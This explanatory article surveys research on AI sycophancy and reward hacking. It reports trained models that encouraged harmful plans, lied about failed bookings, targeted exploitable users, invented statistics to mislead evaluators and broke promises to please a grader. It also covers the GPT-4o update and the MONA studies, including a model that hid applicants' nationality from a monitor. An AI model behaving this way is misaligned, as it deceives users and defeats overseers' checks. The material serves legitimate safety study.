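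Shapira and colleagues didn't test the conjecture. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant evidence from three collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on replies in their own conversations. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment contains comparisons by annotators from five countries, collected to study differences in values.

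The researchers used an AI grader to measure how strongly each reply validated the user's claim. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more validating reply was preferred than the less validating one.

| Kind of claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

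The last row fits the conjecture, since the preference for validation is by far the strongest where users vote on their own conversations. But the overall figure is higher in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, and the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models. A proper test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same pairs of replies.

When raters prefer a response that validates the user, they are often right to, because the user is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that these ratings could still teach a reward model to reward agreement in general. The model might then reward agreement with false claims, even if raters had good reasons for every choice they made.

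### How much preference training adds

The reweighting formula describes a change from a starting point, so it doesn't explain sycophancy that a model already had. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy before and after preference training in three families of open models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models had been trained to imitate example replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Their sycophancy scores after that stage were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

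These results suggest that ratings aren't the main source of sycophancy in these models, at least not directly. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so some of the sycophancy could have come from ratings at that earlier stage. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this.

The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models. Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt claimed was correct. But these models mostly kept an answer they had already given when a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. All the versions with further training gave up their answers more often.

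Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that a model from one of the same families, OLMo 3, abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. They looked for the tilt that Shapira and colleagues describe and didn't find it. When exactly one reply in a training pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

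Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the replies. In about half the data, a large model had written all the preferred replies and a small one all the rejected replies, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to pressure. Training on the difference between their replies passed this tendency on, although the pairs contained no obvious examples of it. When they swapped the labels so that training favoured the small model's replies, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%.

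A developer can therefore remove the visible tilt from a set of comparisons and still train a more sycophantic model. But OLMo 3's preference data came largely from AI models and AI judges, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model on people's immediate approval.

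## What happened when models were trained on immediate approval?

In one study, a chatbot trained on simulated users' approval learned to encourage harmful plans, even in single-turn conversations. OpenAI believes that thumbs-up data from real users contributed to a sycophantic update of GPT-4o in 2025. The evidence on paid raters is weaker. In the best-known experiment, training made wrong answers more convincing, but the model was rarely given enough of the text to work out the right answers.

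### One-turn conversations with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. They trained it further in four settings where a careful or honest reply could earn a poor rating.

| Setting | Turns | What the simulated user rates highly | What the model learned |
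|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage the user |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree, however extreme the view |
| Booking assistance | 2 | A successful booking, although the booking tool fails | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
| Action advice | 2 | The conversation after a harmful action that turned out to be pleasant | To leave out the risks, so that the user acts |

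In each round of training, the chatbot answered a batch of opening messages. A second language model, told to take the user's perspective, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They had tried asking for thumbs directly, but language models were bad at giving them only occasionally, as people do. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, and began the next round with the new version.

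Even in the one-turn settings, the model learned to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training, although it had almost never given harmful replies before.

The users in therapy-style conversations described temptations such as drinking, gambling or theft. One was a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction who was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model told her that this was borrowing, not stealing, and explained how to avoid notice. On political questions, the model had often agreed with users before training, and afterwards it endorsed even the most extreme opinions.

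Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming". They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person, but their model mostly exploits what users already reward. The pharmacist, for example, already wanted someone to tell her the risk was acceptable, so scoring the reply by what she wanted before reading it would not have protected her.

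### What the second turn adds

In the action-advice setting, by contrast, a user who is unsure about, say, trying smoking asks for advice and may then act on it. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who choose the harmful action enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. This is a small-scale case of delayed influence, because the advice is rewarded in the next turn. A per-turn objective would remove that later reward, but it would not change the reward for encouraging the pharmacist.

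The booking assistance task also lasts two turns, but the model can gain from lying in the first. The user can't see that the booking tool has failed, so a false confirmation earns a good rating at once, while reporting the error tends to earn a bad one. This is a conversational version of the hidden error message and an example of deceptive inflation. The model also learned to raise doubts about the trip, such as by mentioning the weather in New York, or to continue as if it had never tried to book.

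These four settings don't show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with runs of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as multi-step methods improve.

### When only 2 percent of users are exploitable

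Many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement in a therapy-style conversation, so Williams and colleagues ran the experiment again with two kinds of user. Exploitable users, described in background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The other users, described as independent, preferred sound advice. The model received these notes with each message, much as a commercial chatbot can use its memory of a user.

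Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose most users rate careful advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while exploitable users rate them 4 and 9.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Careful advice for everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
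| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Encouragement for exploitable users only | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.1, but it is still the policy with the highest average. The 98 percent who prefer good advice don't protect the other 2 percent, because they rate only the replies they receive. A smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but doesn't change which reply each member would rate highest.

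The model needs some way to recognize the exploitable users. With the same invented ratings, encouraging a user of unknown type raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is exploitable is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. If 2 percent of users were exploitable and the model had no clues about which ones, it would do best to give everyone careful advice.

Follow-up experiments, with equal numbers of the two kinds of user, tested which clues would do:

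- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because that description makes a safety-trained model more careful.
- When there were no notes and the messages gave little away, the model struggled to tell the users apart in one turn but had no trouble in two.
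- When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the user's type during a longer conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

Limiting a conversation to one turn can make targeting harder, because the model has less chance to learn about the user. A per-turn objective doesn't impose that limit, since the model can still read earlier messages and stored notes.

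### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. One was to mix in public data that teaches models to prefer safe replies. Even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations did not fall by much.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers varied its instructions, had it score harm on a five-point scale, and in one version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

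In the one-turn settings, the filter removed many of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still become consistently harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. This would be harder for an outside reader to identify as misconduct, since doubts about a trip can be reasonable.

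Standard tests often missed the problem as well. Even when every user in training was exploitable, the models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2 percent of users were exploitable, there was no difference. A general test is unlikely to include the clues that trigger the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, so a developer relying on those scores could wrongly conclude that the added data had fixed the problem.

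Williams and colleagues also let one trained model write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model usually justified harmful encouragement as being good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" because reinforcement learning (RL) had rewarded the model's replies but had never included the reasoning. They don't treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

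### How much simulated users can show

The same pattern appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. The greater weakness is that no person rated the responses. In most settings, the rater was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers specified in its prompt which responses each kind of user would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings does, but not how many real people would give them.

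Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings aren't representative in every setting. They argue that the ratings are plausible for a minority of users, and the 2 percent result requires only a minority. The experiments on advice about quarrels support part of this, since people rated approving responses above disapproving ones when readers had judged the behaviour wrong. But being told you were right in a quarrel is very different from being told to steal medication, and no experiment has measured how many people would reward that advice.

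The researchers did not repeat the training with real users. Deploying each new version to collect ratings would have been expensive and, in settings such as therapy talk, ethically doubtful. They point out that some well-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimize for some form of user feedback. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the feedback caused those replies.

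### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes how the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company had reason to think it would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

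Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their behaviour with that of other users. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the update.

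Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though they weren't testing for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing too readily will look better when it is judged by users' approval. The testers could notice the problem because they were judging the model's character instead of whether they liked an answer to their own question.

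The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

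The update also included new ways of using memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

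This explanation fits the theory that training amplifies any tilt in the reward towards agreement. But OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the thumbs-up signal had or how much each change contributed, and it hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without each change. The system prompt may also have played a part, in which case some of the sycophancy came from instructions rather than training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on its behaviour.

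The incident is therefore good evidence that a major developer trained a model on users' immediate approval and released it when it was sycophantic, a problem that had not shown up in users' approval. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause of the sycophancy.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

With paid annotators, a model can usually learn only tactics that work on annotators in general, such as making wrong answers look right.

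Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people even when developers don't intend it to, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

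In one version of the reading task, the reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and in the other on users' votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

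Evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they approved an answer, how often they approved a wrong one (false positives), and how often they made either error, approving a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one.

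| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, in points | False positives, before and after | Misjudged answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of answers after the model's training, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

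The evaluators took at least as much care after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the newer programs. Most evaluators made more errors after the training, between 71 and 90 percent of them depending on the case.

After RLHF, errors in the model's replies were harder to find. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one example it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found them harder to check by reading.

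When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. They concluded that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, had caused the problem.

### The missing stories

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). Carroll also worked on the experiment with simulated users. The three accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment they examined shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

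The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. During training, the reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it couldn't check the argument against the passage.

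A model in this position can rarely work out the right answer, and it loses no reward for a wrong answer if its argument sounds good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Before this training, it had already chosen B 88.5 percent of the time.

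A repaired version of the experiment gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2 because it can read longer texts, and the model had to reason before choosing an answer. The prompts also included a system for marking which quotations matched the story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 to 50 percent. Both versions started near the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

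To test how much the missing text mattered, they removed it again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story mattered most for learning the task. But unlike in the original, accuracy didn't fall as reward rose. The missing text alone therefore can't explain the original fall, although the post's summary attributes the fall entirely to it. The change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

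This last run doesn't rule out the original concern, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may be learning to sound convincing without learning to be right. Only people judging its answers could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain the models for the other reading version or for programming. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

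The original authors replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check every claim against a long article, so a reward model without the article is a realistic stand-in for such people. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that popular training software often shortens them. They maintained that their experiment shows unintended deception, but accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

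Their first point is reasonable for tasks where raters can't check the facts, and it is useful to know what training does in those cases. But the paper presents its set-up as standard practice and doesn't mention the shortened passages or the missing story. Developers would normally want at least the model to have the text it is asked about. A hurried annotator with the article open can also find some errors, whereas this reward model had no text to check answers against.

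The human results are still informative about what such training can produce. The evaluators had the passage in front of them, and the model's wrong answers misled them more often after training than before. But the size of the increase is specific to a setup in which the model could rarely find the correct answer and the reward couldn't detect it. The repaired experiment suggests that training may improve accuracy instead when the model can find the correct answer and the reward can detect it.

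### Learning to side with the grader

In all these experiments, a model could have learned particular habits that happened to score well, such as encouraging users or inventing statistics. It could also have learned a more general tendency to work out what the grader wants and provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

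When users and the grader want the same thing, a model that serves its users behaves like one that serves its grader. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model to believe that users and the grader wanted different things. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the difference between them must come from their beliefs about the grader.

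The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. On average across 14 coding tests, the o3 versions' tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law grew during training. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the increase was not simply due to later versions absorbing documents better. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

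In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
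|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, far more reliably than the early version did. A similar gap appeared on a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

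The graders in this training were automated, and most of the tests involved programming, so the results don't show that o3 learned to please people. Højmark and colleagues warn that the tendency can depend on context and that a model may follow simpler rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. Still, the results make it plausible that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval itself. Such a model could adapt to a new rater's weaknesses without further training if it could guess them.

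Newer models have shown signs of the same habit. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 developed internal signals related to graders, and that these signals grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed them, the model's behaviour changed and it received less reward.

### Sycophancy in current models

Developers now report on sycophancy when they release models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that the company is also watching for the opposite fault. The comparison shows that a developer can make a new version of a model less sycophantic, but it doesn't separate the effect of human ratings from other changes in training.

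Test scores are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model released in November 2026. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The figures don't concern sycophancy specifically, but a model that disagrees with users more readily when it suspects a test would look less sycophantic in an audit than it is in ordinary use.

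## Is influence within a turn easier to deal with than influence across turns?

Defenders of short horizons accept that a per-turn objective does not eliminate flattery and misleading answers. They argue that these are easier to deal with because training no longer rewards hidden multi-step plans, and overseers can examine each step on its own. Experiments support this argument when the concern is a plan such as rigging a test. The argument is weaker for influence on raters, because a misleading reply has already misled the rater who is supposed to notice it.

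### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, divide it into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward over several steps, at least two of which were necessary together but not sufficient alone. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is multi-step, because the first exposure loses points and only later exposures make up for the loss. The paper classifies sycophancy as single-step.

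Multi-step hacks are harder to catch partly because there are so many possible sequences of actions. Early steps can also make later ones harder to evaluate reliably, or lead to situations that no human understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Go has an exact reward, so winning showed that the strategy was good. With a flawed reward, an equally baffling strategy could score well and still be harmful.

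Filan interviewed David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner's intuition is that a system has far more ways to trick an overseer in ten steps than in one. He is much more worried about multi-step tricks, which he expects to be more severe and harder to fix.

### Foresight from the overseer

Short-sighted training has an obvious drawback, which is that a system gets no credit for useful preparation. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind, keeps the horizon at one step and adds a second reward to make up for this:

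r_MONA = r_I + r_A

The term r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and r_A, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. If a coding agent spends a step reading documentation and has produced nothing yet, r_I is zero, but r_A is positive if the overseer expects the reading to help. The system can learn to prepare for the future in ways that make sense to the overseer, but later rewards never reinforce earlier actions.

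The overseer can spend a long time on this estimate, or consult other people and AI systems, but should not look at what the action led to.

Farquhar and colleagues use the notion of an instrumental control incentive to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the two current rewards. They point out that, since approval is one of those rewards, a MONA agent can still gain by making a human rater believe that its action will turn out well. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer judges it can make single-step hacking more likely.

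### An experiment with loan applications

The paper's clearest numbers come from a two-step task that the researchers gave to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first summarized a loan application, and a second model deducted points if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The first model then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the application. It earned 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and lost 1 point otherwise.

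The researchers constructed the data so that every Welsh applicant was labelled "accept" and every English applicant "reject". Whether income exceeded expenses predicted the label only 70 percent of the time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a model that uses it can reach 1.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary. The model scored well above 0.4, although the penalties for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score dropped sharply.

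The MONA model received the same rewards, but the reward for the decision no longer reached the summary. It scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. Ordinary training still produced the hidden code, so the monitor explains little of the result. Cutting the link between the two steps removed the behaviour, even though the monitor could not detect it.

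### What MONA leaves unsolved

Farquhar and colleagues say MONA cannot solve sycophancy and recommend combining it with other methods. They also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because a system can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. They consider it unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and propose it for much more capable ones.

In another of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The model could cheat in a single step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, and that they penalized long programs to prevent it. The defenders consider this kind of problem easier because someone can see the trick in a single output and change the reward.

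Influence on a rater may be harder to fix. A programmer who reads the hard-coded answers can see that they are a cheat, but a user who reads a reassuring falsehood may see nothing wrong. The paper advises designers to shrink each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. This helps when the difficulty comes from the number of actions, but it does little for a rater who lacks the facts, because a false claim can fit into one sentence. The argument that single-step hacks are easier to oversee is therefore strongest when the overseer is not the person being influenced.

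Lindner also says that RLHF, as developers usually do it, is "kind of MONA already" because it optimizes a single response. If so, the chatbot that encouraged the pharmacist shows what can go wrong even without an incentive for longer plans. Any outside reader could have spotted its worst replies, which supports the defenders, but filtering out those replies did not reliably stop the behaviour.

Filan also asks why the MONA model in the coding experiment doesn't write trivial tests, since an overseer who checks only whether tests are correct would reward them as much as thorough ones. Lindner answers that models aren't initially inclined to write trivial tests, and that the AI judge probably preferred thorough tests a little despite its instructions. More generally, he expects the preparation for a hack to look odd to an overseer and so to score slightly worse than honest work.

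Flattery doesn't fit this expectation, because a flattering reply can score well immediately. Months of such replies may also make a user easier to please, and a per-turn objective rewards each one. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system can arrive at a long-term hack by chance if the preparatory steps happen to be rewarded in the short term. They think this is unlikely, and much less dangerous than a system that optimizes for the hack. That seems right for many hacks, but it is easy to imagine flattery leading to one this way.

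### Approvers who see the result but not the path

The overseer's approval can also fail. Filan describes a dangerous middle range of foresight, in which the overseer correctly predicts an attractive result but doesn't notice the bad way in which the system will reach it. For example, an AI might propose a corporate structure that will clearly be profitable, and the overseer might approve it without realizing that the profits depend on something shady. An overseer with less foresight, who can't see that a step will lead to a high reward later, has no reason to approve it, and one who sees the whole plan, including the harm, will reject it.

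Lindner thinks this middle range is less likely than either extreme, but he agrees that some ways of producing approval could fall into it. One is a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well a task will go. In the loan experiment, traders who noticed the hidden code would predict a high score, and their bets would raise the approval without revealing the reason.

Replacing a perfect overseer with an imperfect one can also make the system much less useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in a small grid world from the original paper. The system is meant to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ends the task. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes in and collect the reward twice.

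| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released. The ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. For the last row, Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. A system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might have improved the system or brought the hacking back.

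### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against this kind of training in an online essay in 2020. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied to him. Much of their disagreement arose because they used "myopia" to mean different things.

Ngo called training myopic if the system maximizes only its next reward and the supervisor judges each action without considering its later results. He considered this a serious handicap. If an agent sends an email, a myopic supervisor has to judge immediately whether that was a good idea, while ordinary training can give no reward at first and then a high or low one when the reply arrives.

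He also doubted that the handicap buys any safety. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s. Ngo pointed out that an ordinary reward with a long horizon can favour exactly the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation, s′. Approval already includes an estimate of the future, so the formula subtracts the part the system will collect later. An ordinary learner that adds up these rewards ends up valuing each action at M. If the supervisor approves of actions for their long-term promise, either kind of training gives a system reason to think about the long term.

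Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking, but he defended the training because he expected mistakes in approval to do less damage than mistakes in a reward that a system adds up over a long horizon. His example was a boat-racing system that went round in circles because its reward favoured circling, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo replied that a supervisor who watched an ordinary system just as closely could notice the same fault and correct the reward.

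They came closest to agreement on approval given after the fact. Shah suggested that a supervisor could watch a whole sequence of actions and then approve or disapprove of each one. He still counted this as myopic, since the algorithm itself doesn't pass credit back from later rewards. Ngo called it "semi-myopia" and argued that it restores the incentive to manipulate. If a system's first ten actions gradually persuade the supervisor that the eleventh situation is wonderful, a supervisor who judges only at the end will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them. Shah accepted that if the worry is manipulation over a certain number of actions, the supervisor shouldn't wait that long before judging.

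Ngo is right about this case. The supervisor scores every action from the cognitive state that the whole sequence produced, as in the final-reward objective, so setting the algorithm's horizon to one gives no protection. Farquhar and colleagues later found a similar effect with no human to manipulate. In one version of the loan experiment, they let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The summaries began to encode nationality again, because approval now depended on the outcome. This complicates efforts to improve ratings, since knowing the outcome would often help a misled rater.

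Ngo thought that even a supervisor who only predicts the future could be manipulated. He imagined a system that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the opening, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI, and the imagined propaganda makes the supervisor like the opening more. Ngo argued that predictions too vague for this to happen are also too vague for difficult work. For example, nobody could approve the right bolts for a rocket months ahead without predicting the design in detail. Shah hoped to avoid the problem by using overseers more capable than the systems they train. When Filan raised the novel example with Lindner, Lindner accepted that a manipulative policy could be optimal under MONA but thought that training was unlikely to produce one.

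Hubinger cared more about how the trained model thinks. He considered a model myopic if its goal concerns only its own output, not the output's effects. He favoured training a model to imitate its overseer, scoring each answer by how close it was to the one the overseer would have given. A manipulative answer gains nothing from its effect on a reader, because no reader's reaction enters the score. Ngo accepted this as an exception but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods. Of the three approaches, only imitation would stop a reply from gaining by its effect on the person who rates it, because Ngo's and Shah's versions of myopic training both keep a supervisor who reads the output and then scores it.

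### How much influence fits into a short exchange

Recent experiments suggest that one conversation can be enough to change someone's mind, so a short horizon may not prevent most of the damage, as it would if persuasion took months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. After four weeks of ordinary use, some of them spent eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

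The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

Besides duration, the conditions differed in how much the chatbot discussed basic income. The policy came up at least once for only 60 percent of the covert group, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage economic topics. The chatbot mentioned it only in passing, and at most once in a conversation. If only the people who saw a mention were affected, the effect on them averaged about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

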